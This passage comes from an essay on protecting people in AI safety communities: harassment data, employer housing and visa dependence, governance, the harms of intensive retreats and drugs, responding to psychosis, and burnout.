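The US National Science Foundation's survey of the US Antarctic Program had a better starting point, because the foundation knew whom it was trying to reach. Of the 2,760 eligible people from the 2022–2024 seasons, 679 responded (NSF, 2025). Among the 521 who completed the questions about their own experiences, 212 (40.7%) reported at least one of 23 behaviours, which ranged from sexual jokes to assault. Even if nobody else had experienced any of these behaviours, that would be about 8% of everyone eligible.

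About half of the victims said the most recent incident happened outside working hours, and 41% said it happened in a common area. Supervisors were the perpetrators in only 17.6% of cases. More than half of the victims felt nervous or scared about meeting the perpetrator again, and such meetings are hard to avoid on an Antarctic station. Keeping managers out of an organisation's shared house therefore solves only part of the problem. Residents who report a housemate also need somewhere else to sleep that night.

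Telling people the rules is not enough either. Few of the scientists Clancy and colleagues surveyed knew how to report an incident, and most who did report one were unhappy with the result. In Antarctica 85% knew their options, yet few victims made an official report. NSF puts the share at 20.2%, but describes this in one place as a share of all victims and in another as a share of the 40% who had talked to someone, so the true figure may be one in five or one in twelve. *Testing the effectiveness of interactive training on sexual harassment and assault* evaluated a 90-minute course for field staff at a US state agency. The course raised their knowledge and confidence for several months, with a smaller effect on what they intended to do. These results are some reason to run the course, but they don't show that it reduces assaults.

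A strict housing rule would bar employers from owning or choosing their staff's homes. This would be hard on a foreign fellow who comes to Berkeley for ten weeks, since few landlords will give her a lease. A more lenient rule would let the organisation provide rooms if an outside manager runs the house, nobody lives with a person who decides on their contract, and residents can stay for a fixed period after the job ends. Without this last protection, people who live in an employer's property may have weaker rights than ordinary tenants. Warning signs include residents having to ask permission for a sister to visit, and a manager mentioning at work what time somebody came home.

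### What it costs to walk out

Suppose a fellow lives in her employer's housing and has $3,000 saved. To leave, she needs $4,500 for a deposit and the first month's rent, and $4,000 to live on for two months while she looks for work.

- Total needed: $4,500 + $4,000 = $8,500.
- Shortfall: $8,500 − $3,000 = $5,500.

To compare remedies, suppose rent is $1,500 a month and the deposit is $3,000. The $4,000 then covers the second month's rent and $2,500 of other expenses. Suppose also that the organisation has ten fellows, that two leave early, and that the organisation pays the same for a room as a fellow would.

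| Remedy | Her shortfall | Extra cost to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,500 | $0 |
| A guaranteed exit payment of $5,500 | $0 | $11,000 |
| Two rent-free months in the room after the job ends | $4,000, due when she moves out | $6,000 |
| Cash instead of a room, with the fellow paying her own deposit | $5,500 | $0 |
| Cash instead of a room, with the organisation paying the deposit | $2,500 | $30,000 |

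The notice period mainly gives her time. She spends $2,500 during the two months and has $500 left, so she still can't pay the $4,500 she needs to move unless she has started earning. During those months she also lives among the colleagues she has just left.

If an organisation gives a new employee cash for housing instead of a room, she has her own lease, so she can resign without moving house and her manager can't evict her during an argument. But the cash helps less than one might expect if she has to pay the deposit herself, because she uses up her savings on the first day and is just as short of money when she wants to leave. An organisation that lends her the deposit should not make the loan repayable on the day she resigns, because that would make it harder for her to leave.

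The exit payment is the cheapest way to close the whole gap. She should get it before she has to move, whether she resigns or is dismissed, and someone other than her manager should hold the money. It should come without conditions. Pace summarized Nonlinear's founders as saying they had offered Alice rooms with friends after she left if she promised not to tell those friends lies about them. The founders may only have wanted to protect themselves from false stories, but someone who needs a place to sleep that night can't easily negotiate over what counts as a lie.

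### Visas

A foreign employee who loses her job can also lose the right to stay in the country. Workers on an H-1B visa, a common US visa for skilled staff, generally have up to 60 days after their job ends to find another sponsor, change their status or leave. Sponsored skilled workers in Britain usually get about as long. An American employer must offer to pay an H-1B worker's fare home if it dismisses her early, but not if she resigns.

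The strictest rule is that a separate body, such as a university, sponsors a foreign researcher's visa, so that no founder can end her stay by firing her. Few small organisations can arrange this, and if they all insisted on it, many foreign researchers would get no job at all. The workable alternative is for the organisation to sponsor her directly but pay for a lawyer who acts for her, give her copies of every document, and promise to pay her fare home however the job ends. If a manager brings up her visa during a disagreement about her work, the arrangement has already gone wrong. It is worse if the organisation keeps her passport "for safety", which is a reason to call in outside help at once.

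### Reporting lines

The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows some dual relationships, but psychologists must avoid a second role that could reasonably be expected to impair their judgement or to risk exploiting or harming the other person. The code also bans specific overlaps that experience has shown to be dangerous. Lecturers may not provide course-required therapy to students they grade, and therapists may not have sex with current clients, or with former clients for at least two years after therapy ends.

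The only psychologist in a small town may have to treat the woman who runs the grocery, and many AI safety communities are small enough for similar overlaps. A strict rule would forbid anyone who decides on a person's pay, references or grants from also being their landlord, lender, therapist or housemate. A more lenient rule would allow some overlaps if both people declare them and someone else makes those decisions. The strict rule should apply to therapy-like work, because a manager can't forget what he has learned about an employee's fears. Declaring a shared house or an old friendship is often enough.

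The lenient rule works only if someone else can take over when a manager steps aside. At Nonlinear, an employee with a complaint about one founder could take it only to that founder's partner or to the brother of one of the couple. An organisation can check whether its rule is being followed by counting how often managers have stepped aside in the past year. If several managers live with people they manage and none has ever stepped aside, the rule is not being followed.

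### Romance between unequal colleagues

Since August 2025 the Office for Students, which regulates universities in England, has required them to take at least one step that could make a significant and credible difference in protecting students from conflicts of interest and abuse of power. Universities can meet this requirement by banning intimate relationships between students and the staff who teach or supervise them, but they may choose other steps. The regulator had also consulted on a looser measure, a register of relationships. Employers can similarly forbid relationships in which one partner has authority over the other, or allow them if the couple disclose the relationship and the senior partner gives up all authority over the junior one.

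A ban on all relationships between senior and junior people is easier to explain than a disclosure rule, and it spares a junior researcher from having to turn down someone who writes her references. But people in a small field who work long hours together will sometimes fall in love, and a complete ban would probably lead many of them to hide it. A ban is sensible where one person has direct power over the other, which in AI safety includes mentors and grant-makers as well as managers, and disclosure can cover other relationships.

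Formal titles don't reflect all of this power. Alice had a casual relationship with Drew Spartz, who was her colleague, her housemate and the brother of the man who paid her. She says Woods told her that she would probably have to become monogamous or leave the organisation. Woods says she had advised against dating that particular man. Either way, Alice could not end or continue the relationship without affecting her job and her home. When a couple has to be separated at work, it is worth recording who moves. If the junior partner always moves, junior staff are penalised for disclosing a relationship, and people will stop disclosing them.

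### A board that can remove the leader

All these rules need someone who can enforce them against the founder. Under a strict rule, most directors have no family, romantic, financial or housing tie to the founder, the directors meet regularly without the founder, and a simple majority can dismiss the founder. Under a lenient rule, the founder keeps control and takes advice from one or two outsiders. Founders of tiny organisations have fair reasons to prefer the lenient rule, because independent people who understand the work are scarce and a board of strangers might slow the project down or change its purpose. A two-person project can probably manage with an outside adviser for its first year, but not once it employs or houses people.

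A board's formal power to dismiss a leader may still not be enough to remove him. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A founder who personally pays the wages is even harder to remove. According to Pace, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Nonlinear $599,000 in early 2022, but Alice's and Chloe's money came from Emerson Spartz personally. If a board had dismissed him, it would have had to find them wages and housing the same day. A donor-founder should therefore give the money to the organisation in advance and let someone else run the payroll.

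A board that has never refused the leader anything may just have a good leader, but it is more worrying if directors learn from gossip that an employee has left. A director should talk to every employee who leaves, because departing employees rarely tell their boss the whole truth. Nonlinear's founders held Chloe's exit interviews themselves, and more than a year later they told Pace they were still a bit unsure why she had quit.

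## Setting limits on psychological techniques, retreats and drugs

A researcher who believes humanity may die because too few people work on AI safety will probably notice how much of her own week she wastes. Brennan describes people who think their trauma, depression or procrastination is keeping them from preventing extinction, and who would do anything to fix it. Some have found no way to help yet, so they work on themselves. Brennan partly blames Yudkowsky's essays, which seemed to promise readers that better thinking would let them help shape humanity's future.

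This reasoning is mistaken even if AI is as dangerous as she fears. High stakes make a productive year of research more valuable, but they also make losing a year worse. Suppose a technique has a 10% chance of making her 20% more productive for a year and a 2% chance of leaving her too ill to work that year.

- Expected gain: 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 of a year's work.
- Expected loss: 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 of a year's work.

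The two cancel out even without counting her suffering, and they would still cancel out if her work were a million times more important. Anyone who wants to use such a technique on a colleague therefore needs to know how well it works and how often it harms people, however important the mission.

### The practices

A debugging session may start with a small problem, such as a habit of ignoring email, and move on to someone's childhood or marriage. In circling, people sit together and say what they notice and feel about each other at that moment, often with everyone's attention on one member. Intensive meditation means days or weeks of silence, with many hours of sitting and often little sleep. Some groups also take drugs together. One of Brennan's interviewees described ten friends in a house with the curtains drawn, taking a lot of MDMA and talking endlessly about what their ideas implied.

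Talking about feelings in a small group is common. In *Theory & Practice*, the psychiatrist Irvin Yalom cites a survey in which 40% of American adults belonged to a small group that met regularly and offered its members care and support. Most of these groups were Sunday school classes or Bible study groups. The practice becomes riskier as sessions get longer and more intense, and when the leader also tells participants what their reactions mean.

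### How often people come to harm

Encounter groups, which were popular in America around 1970, are probably the closest well-studied relative of debugging and circling. In *Encounter Groups: First Facts* (1973), Morton Lieberman, Irvin Yalom and Matthew Miles reported on a little over 200 Stanford students they had placed in 18 groups, each of which met for about 30 hours. Months later they looked for "casualties", people who had suffered lasting psychological harm from the group. They found 16, which was about 8% of the students who started and 9.4% of those who finished.

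The leaders' style mattered more than their school of therapy. Charismatic leaders who confronted members and pushed them towards strong emotion did the most damage. Leaders who were warm and helped members make sense of what was happening got better results. The leaders were also poor at noticing who had been harmed, while other members of the group were much better at it. The people harmed tended to have started with low self-esteem and high hopes of changing, which would also describe many of the recruits Brennan writes about.

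Kurzweil (1973) objected that the setting was artificial. The students earned credit for a course on "Race and Prejudice", whereas people joined ordinary encounter groups for other reasons too, such as looking for a partner. This is a good reason not to apply the 8% directly to a rationalist workshop. But the rate could be higher in a shared house, because the students could go back to their dormitories and never see the leader again, which a fellow who lives with her debugger can't do.

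Estimates of how often meditation causes harm depend heavily on how researchers ask. In 2020 Farias and colleagues reviewed 83 studies with about 6,700 participants and estimated that 8.3% had an adverse effect, most commonly anxiety or depression. The rate was 3.7% in experiments and 33.2% in observational studies. Experimenters often exclude vulnerable people and may not ask about harm in detail, while surveys can attract people with something bad to report. In 2021 Britton and colleagues questioned 96 people closely after eight-week mindfulness courses. More than half had had at least one unpleasant effect from meditating, and between 6% and 14% had lasting bad effects. These courses involved far less practice than a retreat, so we can't infer from them what happens to people who meditate for twelve hours a day.

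Psychedelics look fairly safe in clinical trials. Hinkle and colleagues pooled such trials in 2024 and found no serious adverse events among healthy participants, and a rate of about 4% among people who already had a psychiatric or neurological disorder. However, trial staff usually turn away anyone with a history of psychosis and stay with participants until the drug wears off, and people who take psychedelics at a party in a shared house may have neither safeguard.

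Myran and colleagues (2024) followed 5,217 residents of Ontario who had visited an emergency department because of a hallucinogen. Within three years, doctors had diagnosed about 4% of them with schizophrenia or a related disorder, compared with 0.15% of the general population. The risk was still about 3.5 times as high after the researchers allowed for earlier mental illness and other drug use. Some of these people may already have been becoming ill, so the study doesn't prove that the drugs caused the illness, and its findings may not apply to the many users who never need a hospital. Still, anyone who has had a reaction bad enough to need emergency care needs medical follow-up after the drug has worn off.

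### MAPLE

The Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth (MAPLE) is a Buddhist monastery in rural Vermont. On its recruitment page, *Becoming a MAPLE Steward*, it looks for people who care deeply about existential risks and feel an urgent need to act. Its head teacher, Soryu Forall, has more recently turned the monastery's attention to building a superintelligent AI that would "turn the world into a monastery".

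Kyle Hubbard lived at MAPLE from May 2020 to September 2023 and attended 26 group retreats. In *The high control dynamics at MAPLE* (2026), he writes that residents slept about six hours a night in ordinary weeks and about five on the monthly retreats. He also made two solitary retreats, of 39 and 77 days, sitting in meditation for 10 to 14 hours a day. On solitary retreats, residents spoke only to Forall, about four times a week, for one to twenty minutes. According to Hubbard, Forall shamed exhausted people and flew into sudden rages at them, then praised them. When residents broke down, leaders told them they were shedding a delusion and that the training was working, so no symptom could count as a reason to stop.

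Hubbard also credits MAPLE with lasting friendships, freedom from addictions and real spiritual insight. He calls going there the best decision he ever made and leaving the second best.

Hubbard knows of five residents who he believes became psychotic during or after their training, two of whom were hospitalized against their will. He divides the five by about 35 residents to get a rate of 14%, and compares it with a lifetime rate of about 3% among American adults. But 35 was the most who lived there at once, and many more passed through. If 150 people trained in those years, five cases would be about 3%. Even that would be worrying, because they fell ill within a few years rather than over a lifetime. Hubbard also suspects there were cases he never heard about. Nobody has published a count of everyone who trained there, so the rate is unknown.

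Other parts of his letter are stronger evidence. In January 2022 Forall himself asked a resident with training as a therapist to interview former trainees. By Hubbard's account, trainees in the eleven interviews described powerful retreats and close friendships, but also panic attacks, hospital visits and severe distress caused by teachings about the collapse of society. Hubbard has since made a 90-day retreat under a different teacher and did not feel destabilised at the end. He was more experienced by then, but the comparison suggests the way Forall ran the retreats did more harm than their length.

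About half of Hubbard's quotations come from memory. Ben Pace, who had published the allegations against Nonlinear, helped pay Hubbard's living costs while he wrote, and Brennan commented on drafts. Hubbard says he had formed his view before receiving any of this support, but he, Pace and Brennan are still not three fully independent witnesses when they agree. *An Open Letter to the Monastic Academy and community members*, an earlier complaint by a former apprentice at MAPLE's California branch, alleges negligence and psychological abuse over ten years.

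MAPLE has published an official response to Hubbard. In the discussion under his letter, someone who was present disputed his account of an important meeting about requests from the meditation teacher Shinzen Young, who helped to found MAPLE. Young had asked Forall to talk less about catastrophe to trainees and to stop giving them demanding professional work as part of their unpaid training. Hubbard remembers Forall pacing and attacking Young's integrity. The other witness remembers him presenting the requests and asking everyone to consider them carefully, after which MAPLE adopted some changes. Hubbard replied that Forall's question had been rhetorical. Residents who defended MAPLE after the open letter said that it tells people what a retreat involves and has them read an agreement aloud before the retreat begins. That is good practice, but it can't protect someone who wants to withdraw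 on the ninth day, after little sleep, if the only person she may speak to thinks her doubts are the problem.

### CFAR's workshops

CFAR's practice of testing a new technique on outside volunteers for about an hour has two advantages over MAPLE's approach. The volunteers don't depend on CFAR for work or housing, so they can say if an exercise was useless or upsetting. They also go home afterwards to people who have never heard of the technique.

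A small test of a psychological technique can miss uncommon harms. If a technique seriously harms one person in 50, there is about a 55% chance (0.98^30) that 30 volunteers will all come through it safely, leading its developers to conclude that it is harmless. A one-hour test with a stranger also can't show the effects of a colleague using the technique on someone every week for a year.

After about five years with almost no public workshops, CFAR announced two pilots, for November 2025 and January 2026. It also began calling itself "A" rather than "the" Center for Applied Rationality, because it didn't want to look like the only place to learn rationality. The new name is a modest step away from the belief that only one group can help. Participants' safety depends more on whether CFAR screens applicants and whether it checks on attendees weeks after the workshop. Anyone thinking of attending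 can ask CFAR about both before paying.

### A procedure for organisers

An organisation that runs workshops or retreats, or lets its staff debug each other, can reduce the danger with a few rules. The time limits below are judgements, because no study has established what durations are safe.

- *Screening*: before anyone pays or travels, a clinician asks each applicant in private about past psychosis or mania, close relatives who have had either, recent thoughts of suicide, and drug use. The organisers learn only whether the person can attend. A former director of admissions at MAPLE has said that it never screened people well enough, and that this was partly his own failure.
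- *Consent*: participants read a plain description of the hours, sleep, methods and known harms at least a week ahead. They can leave at any time without explaining themselves, and the organisers keep enough money aside to send them home the same day.
- *Managers*: the ban on therapy by managers also covers debugging, workshops and retreats, and managers don't learn what their staff said in a session. Leaders don't record sessions. Hubbard reports that MAPLE now has a microphone in the room where residents talk privately with Forall, so that they no longer have to bring their own recorders.
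- *Length*: a conversation about someone's mind ends after 90 minutes and doesn't resume until the next day. On a retreat, everyone has eight hours in bed.
- *Outside clinician*: participants can telephone a licensed clinician without asking the leader, and the clinician can end a session or send someone home.
- *Big decisions*: organisers don't ask for donations, vows or new commitments during the event or for a month afterwards. Hubbard describes a participant who gave MAPLE's California branch a large sum after a retreat at which she or he had seemed to lose touch with reality.
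- *Follow-up*: after a month, someone other than the leader calls everybody who came, including those who left early. The caller asks about sleep, mood and work, and whether they are worried about anyone else who was there. The last question uses the Stanford finding that members notice harm their leaders miss.
- *Stopping*: a participant stops if she has hardly slept for two nights, has panic that doesn't settle, talks about suicide, or suddenly believes that she has special powers or that others are plotting against her. If two people show such signs, the organisers end the event.

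For a workshop of 20 people, follow-up calls of 20 minutes each would take about seven hours. The clinician costs more, and a group that can't afford one should not run a ten-day silent retreat, though it can still run a short class on planning or estimation.

It is unacceptable for an employer to organise, pay for or host drug use by its staff under any version of this procedure. A junior researcher can't easily refuse a pill at her director's house, and she can't know beforehand what she will say in front of him once she has taken it.

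### When someone may be psychotic

Someone who is psychotic has lost touch with reality. She may hear voices, hold fixed false beliefs or become too confused to follow a conversation. Her housemates in an AI safety group may miss the signs because they are used to odd ideas. They may mistake three nights without sleep for dedication, and fear of surveillance can sound sensible in a field where some research is secret. At a retreat, people may even have come hoping for visions. Friends also hesitate to get help because they supplied the drugs, or because they think a hospital stay would end her career.

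A change in how a researcher lives is a more useful warning sign of psychosis than the strangeness of her beliefs. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 90% but sleeps, eats and laughs at a friend's jokes is probably not psychotic. If she has not slept for days and thinks a language model is sending her private messages, she needs medical help immediately, even if her fears about AI turn out to be right.

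Her friends should stop all debugging, meditation and drug use at once. One or two people she trusts can stay with her somewhere quiet, and everyone else should leave. They should not argue with her beliefs or pretend to share them, but they can say, "That sounds frightening, and I'd like a doctor to see you." They should call her doctor or a crisis service the same day. People in the United States can call 988, and people in England can call 111 and choose the mental health option.

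Friends should call an ambulance if a member who seems psychotic might hurt herself or someone else, has stopped drinking fluids, can't move or speak, or has a fever. Infections, drug reactions and other physical illnesses can look like psychosis and may kill her if doctors treat them too late. Whoever goes with her should tell the doctors what she has taken, how long she has been awake and when she began to change. Friends sometimes don't mention the drugs because they are afraid of getting into trouble, but this may be the most important information.

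Prompt treatment helps. In 2018 Correll and colleagues pooled ten randomised trials with 2,176 patients in early psychosis. Patients in specialised early-intervention services did better than those in ordinary care on every outcome that could be pooled, including hospital admissions and work or study. Friends should stay alert even if a member recovers once a drug wears off, because a 2020 review by Murrie and colleagues found that about a quarter of people with hallucinogen-induced psychosis were later diagnosed with schizophrenia. Someone outside the group should keep in touch with her for months, and her employer should keep her job and room open so that she has less to fear from asking for help.

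### What adults may choose

There is a reasonable case for leaving people free to do all of this. Adults run ultramarathons and climb mountains, and many come back from hard retreats glad they went. In the discussion of Hubbard's letter, one commenter says that people often join a demanding institution, such as an army, because they want it to take control of their lives and turn them into someone else. *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community* argues that sleep deprivation, intensive indoctrination and heavy demands from an abbot are standard in Eastern and Western monastic traditions, and that critics can't dismiss them just by appealing to secular Western values. Prohibition can also do harm, because people who expect punishment for taking a drug may take it alone and may not call for help when something goes wrong.

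The age of a practice is weak evidence that it is safe, since monasteries have rarely counted the people they harmed. But the argument from freedom is good as long as the person is actually free, which means she knows what she is agreeing to and can change her mind. Hubbard says that people came to MAPLE to find their purpose and then leave to live by it, and learned only after arriving that Forall wanted to replace their ideologies and start a world religion. When one resident decided to leave early and offered to stay several weeks to hand over the work, leaders gave that resident 24 hours to pack.

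A participant can consent only for herself, and only to what she understood at the time. She can't agree on behalf of the housemate who will sit up with her, and she can't make a new promise while drugged, psychotic or worn out from twelve days of silence. Hubbard recalls Forall asking a roomful of residents what proportion of students it would be acceptable to traumatise, and suggesting 20%, 50% or 100%. The residents could accept a risk to their own health, but not to the health of students who had not yet arrived.

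## Preventing burnout when the work seems to decide humanity's survival

A researcher can also burn out in an ordinary office, without a retreat, drugs or a domineering teacher. She might answer messages at midnight, quit her choir, and after two years be unable to make herself open her laptop. Her manager may never have asked her to work this way, in which case rules about bad managers would not have protected her.

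### Burnout, depression and fear

The World Health Organization (2019), in *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"*, defines burnout as the result of chronic stress at work that nobody has managed successfully. It has three dimensions:

- *Exhaustion*: she feels drained of energy.
- *Mental distance*: she feels detached from her job, or negative or cynical about it.
- *Reduced efficacy*: she does her job less well.

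The organisation applies the term "burnout" only to work and does not classify it as a medical condition. The American Medical Association says it is important to rule out adjustment, anxiety and mood disorders, since someone with one of these may need treatment as well as a lighter workload.

Mental distance and reduced efficacy are hard to interpret as signs of burnout in AI safety. A researcher who says her team's work is useless may be burnt out, or she may be right. Her feeling that she achieves nothing could also be accurate, since she gets almost no feedback on whether she has made extinction less likely. A change in her attitude is more informative than the attitude itself. If she defended the project in March, dreads it in September and has learned nothing new about it since, burnout is a likely explanation.

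Depression usually extends beyond the job, whereas a burnt-out researcher may still enjoy a week at her sister's house. If she goes weeks without enjoying anything, even away from work, she should see a doctor, because shorter hours alone may not help. If she is thinking about suicide, she needs help the same day.

Fear of AI can be a reasonable response to what a researcher believes. Psychologists usually ask anxious patients to weigh the evidence for and against a worry. Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that this doesn't help people who have already thought hard about the evidence and still find the danger real. He prefers a question from the psychiatrist David Burns: if a dial controlled how much fear you felt, where would you set it? His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, said she would turn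 hers down a long way, though not to zero. A friend or therapist can ask this without first agreeing with the researcher about how likely extinction is.

### What is known about AI safety workers

The main recent figures come from a survey Greenberg's team ran for the same interview. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. They worked on existential risk, farmed animals or building the effective altruism community, and most were aged 25 to 45.

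Of these respondents, 68% had trouble switching off from work, 59% had some experience of burnout, 56% felt guilt, and 54% felt anxiety or worry about their work. One respondent wrote that because the need is effectively unlimited, "'I did enough today' almost never arrives". Because of problems like these, 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

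The 59% does not show how common burnout is among AI safety workers, because respondents decided for themselves what the word meant and the survey did not measure the three dimensions of burnout. A random sample of this size could easily be off by ten percentage points, and this sample was not random. The figure may be too high because people in distress had more reason to answer, or too low because people who had burnt out and left the field probably never saw the survey.

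The survey also had no comparison group. Junior academics and start-up employees have trouble switching off too, and many AI safety workers face the same short contracts and competition for places. Some respondents said their anxiety fell once they began working on the problem, and a couple complained that the survey gave them no way to record that the work had improved their mental health. So nobody knows what share of AI safety workers are burnt out, or whether belief in the danger makes burnout more common. To find out, researchers would have to give a standard burnout questionnaire to a random sample of AI safety workers, including people who had left, and to people in similar jobs elsewhere.

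*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) is an account by someone who spent that summer at Constellation, a shared workplace for AI safety organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area. It describes a newcomer who burned out quickly and moved back towards a conventional career. Workload alone did not seem to explain the burnout. The newcomer already found it hard to separate work from private life, and people in that setting discuss AI with colleagues over lunch and with housemates at home. A senior programme manager suggested that burnout can be high even among people who don't work the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it harder to stop thinking about the work.

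The same account also reports that some senior people were impressive in a crisis but unclear about what they expected from junior colleagues, and that they forgot tasks that were not urgent. A junior researcher can lose a week of work as a result and blame herself for it.

### Amnesty International's culture of self-sacrifice

Human rights workers are a useful comparison because they also believe that lives depend on their work. The best-documented case is the international secretariat of Amnesty International. In 2018 two of its workers killed themselves. In a note, one made clear that work pressures had played a major part. An independent review found no evidence that work had contributed to the other death. Amnesty then commissioned psychologists from the KonTerra Group to examine how it treated its staff.

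The *Amnesty International Staff Wellbeing Review* (Avula, McKay and Galland, 2019) surveyed 475 of the secretariat's 680 staff and interviewed 75 people, including 13 former employees. Of the survey respondents, 39% said that working at Amnesty had directly caused them mental or physical health problems, 47% said it had not, and the rest were unsure.

Many of these staff interview torture survivors or watch footage of killings. When the reviewers asked staff to choose their five biggest sources of stress from a list of 38, the most common answers were conflicting priorities (33.9%), heavy workload or long hours (32.4%), and too little time or money to do the job properly (31.9%). Just under 20% chose witnessing or hearing about suffering. Ordinary management problems can be a more common source of stress than exposure to suffering, so an AI safety organisation with exhausted staff should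 look at its own management before it blames the stakes of its work.

The mission still mattered, because it made bad management easier to tolerate. One employee described a "martyrdom culture" that encouraged people to sacrifice their wellbeing because the work was so important. Avula and colleagues found that a significant number of staff felt unable or unwilling to leave even when managers bullied them, and that this tacitly condoned the bullying. Many staff thought some managers used the mission to dismiss complaints, on the grounds that employees should be grateful to work there. Others kept quiet for fear of damaging Amnesty's reputation. Civil Society's *‘Bullying culture’ and ‘toxic’ urge to protect brand found at Amnesty International* (2022) reports that a later inquiry into Amnesty's separate British organisation also linked a bullying culture to the urge to protect its reputation.

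A 70% response rate makes this survey much stronger than the one for 80,000 Hours. However, Amnesty had recently moved many jobs from London to regional offices. Experienced people left, and in some places one person now did the work of three or four. This could explain a good part of the stress, although interviewees said the culture was already toxic in the 1990s. The reviewers also thought Amnesty had by far the most severe burnout of the similar organisations they had assessed, so its figures are probably worse than those of a typical human rights group. Climate campaigners, who are also trying to prevent a future catastrophe, might be a closer match for people in AI safety, and it would be valuable to survey both groups with the same questions.

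### Whether every hour counts

People who advise AI safety researchers to rest usually say that rest will help them do more. Greenberg compares a researcher to an Olympic athlete, who would injure herself if she trained at full effort every day. The argument is appealing because it means nobody has to choose between their health and the mission, but it depends on how much time is left.

In a hypothetical example, one researcher works 60 hours a week for 18 months, then collapses and never returns. Her colleague works 40 hours a week throughout. Neither takes a holiday.

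- Overwork until collapse: 60 hours × 78 weeks = 4,680 hours.
- Steady work for five years: 40 hours × 260 weeks = 10,400 hours.
- Steady work for two years: 40 hours × 104 weeks = 4,160 hours.

Over five years, the steady colleague does more than twice as much work as the researcher who collapses. But if only the next two years matter, the researcher who collapses will have worked 520 more hours.

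She should be very sure of her deadline before she relies on this. Suppose she thinks that either only two years matter or five do. Overwork gives her more useful hours on average only if she puts the chance of the two-year case above about 92%. At even odds, overwork is better only if an hour's work is more than eleven times as valuable in the two-year case. Some people think effort counts for more if AI arrives soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* disputes this, pointing out that some projects, such as developing a robust AI safety community in China, look more valuable when there is more time to complete them.

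Fatigue may also make her hours less useful. Over two years, overwork loses its advantage if her average hour is more than 11% less useful than her colleague's. A developer of language models writes in Interconnects' *Burning out* that working too hard pushes people into narrower and less creative approaches. This is one person's experience, but a loss of 11% seems plausible.

Other assumptions favour overwork. Most people who burn out eventually work again. If the overworked researcher recovers within nine months and then works 40 hours a week, she will still have done more than her colleague after five years. An organisation could also replace her when she collapses, and a ruthless director might find that efficient in a field with far more applicants than places. So the productivity argument against overwork can fail even when timelines are long, and it fails for the people whom an employer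 can most easily replace.

### Limits that hold when time is short

Limits on work need a reason that would still hold if people believed they had only two years to prevent a catastrophe. If an employer caps hours only because rest raises output, it has no reason to keep the cap once someone shows that working people to exhaustion would raise output more. This also gives anyone who wants people to work longer a motive to claim that time has run out, and urgency is already a common means of control.

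Anna Salamon of CFAR writes in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022) that skipping sleep can make sense in an emergency that lasts five hours, but not in one that lasts a year. She also thinks people should give up their general health and abilities only if they know how to deal with the emergency. For example, someone who will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage knows that working extra shifts will help her keep it. Salamon thinks most people who burn themselves out over AI lack such knowledge, and that they might contribute at least as much, even within five years, by building up their general abilities.

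Elias Schmied (2026) argues in *A simple argument for trying less hard* that AI safety work can do harm as well as good. A badly designed law could make matters worse, and research meant to make AI safer has sometimes made it more capable. People therefore need to keep asking whether their project should exist. Schmied thinks extreme effort makes this harder because it encourages people to bend the evidence in favour of what they are already doing and leaves them little time to reflect. One commenter replied that a community could still reason well if its members were biased in different directions, as a court can with a prosecutor and a defender. Schmied doubted this because people get no direct feedback on how they affect the distant future, and because a bias towards action also influences which ideas gain status.

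Both arguments are still about results, so a strong enough case for a particular project could outweigh them. Schmied admits to not knowing how much people should reduce their effort. A commenter on Salamon's essay thought many people need nearly the opposite advice, because they could do more than they think without giving up a good life.

The strongest reason to limit work is that an employee's health and time belong to her. An organisation that hires her to reduce the risk of extinction buys only some of her hours, and it owes her safe working conditions for the same reason any other employer does. Short timelines don't weaken this claim. If she has only two years to live, evenings with her children are a larger part of what she has left. *A defence of slowness at the end of the world* makes a similar case for coffee in bed on a Sunday and going to the same pub with one's housemates, as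 things worth doing for their own sake and not as preparation for more work.

In a comment under her essay, Salamon recalls that around 2016 she badly wanted a child but decided to wait until after advanced AI arrived, partly because she thought it might come soon. Most of the trusted people she consulted thought her reasoning was sound. She later sank into what she calls a "bleached out depression" and came to think the decision had contributed to it. Ten years after that decision, the advanced AI she was waiting for has still not arrived.

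These limits apply to what an organisation may demand, expect or reward. A researcher can still spend her Saturday on a proof she loves. A lab that finds a dangerous flaw in a model on Friday can ask people to work through the weekend, provided it says when the effort will end and gives them the days back afterwards. If it asks for a third weekend in a row with no end date, it has too few staff or too many projects.

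### Changing the work or training the worker

An employer can try to prevent burnout by changing the job, for example by cutting projects or giving people more say over their hours. It can also leave the job unchanged and offer counselling, resilience training or a wellbeing app. The second approach is tempting because nobody has to argue about which project to drop.

Amnesty relied heavily on support of this kind. It offered five counselling sessions a year, a wellbeing week and a network of trained colleagues. In the survey, 83% of respondents had not used the counselling in the past year, and only 13% thought Amnesty had enough support for people in psychological distress. Some staff had not heard of the counselling or didn't trust it to be confidential. Nobody tracked how many people used the network of colleagues or whether it helped. One employee had said in an earlier survey that fair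 treatment mattered much more than a peer programme or a health check.

This suggests that counselling did not reach the main causes of stress, but it doesn't prove that changing the workload would have worked better. Neither the Amnesty review nor the 80,000 Hours survey was a trial, so they provide no effect size for either approach. Existing trials of burnout remedies in other occupations, particularly health care, are the right place to look for effect sizes, but their results may not carry over to a team of four in which only one person understands the code.

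Until someone runs a trial in AI safety, it makes sense to begin with the causes that staff name themselves. Several changes are cheap enough to try without strong evidence:

- *Priorities*: one manager gives each person a written list of tasks in order of importance, and adding a task means saying which one moves down.
- *Hours*: managers look at average hours over four weeks. If someone stays above 45, the manager removes work instead of advising her to rest.
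- *Control*: people choose when and where they work unless a task really needs them at a set time. Some Amnesty managers allowed this informally, and staff said it helped, but it depended on having a kind manager.
- *Leave*: a named colleague covers for anyone on holiday, and nobody expects her to read messages.
- *Example*: directors take their own holidays and don't praise people for working through the night.

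An organisation with several teams could also test whether such changes work. It could randomly assign teams to start in January or April, and ask everyone the same few questions about exhaustion, cynicism and efficacy before each date. Each organisation's sample would be small, but organisations could pool their results.

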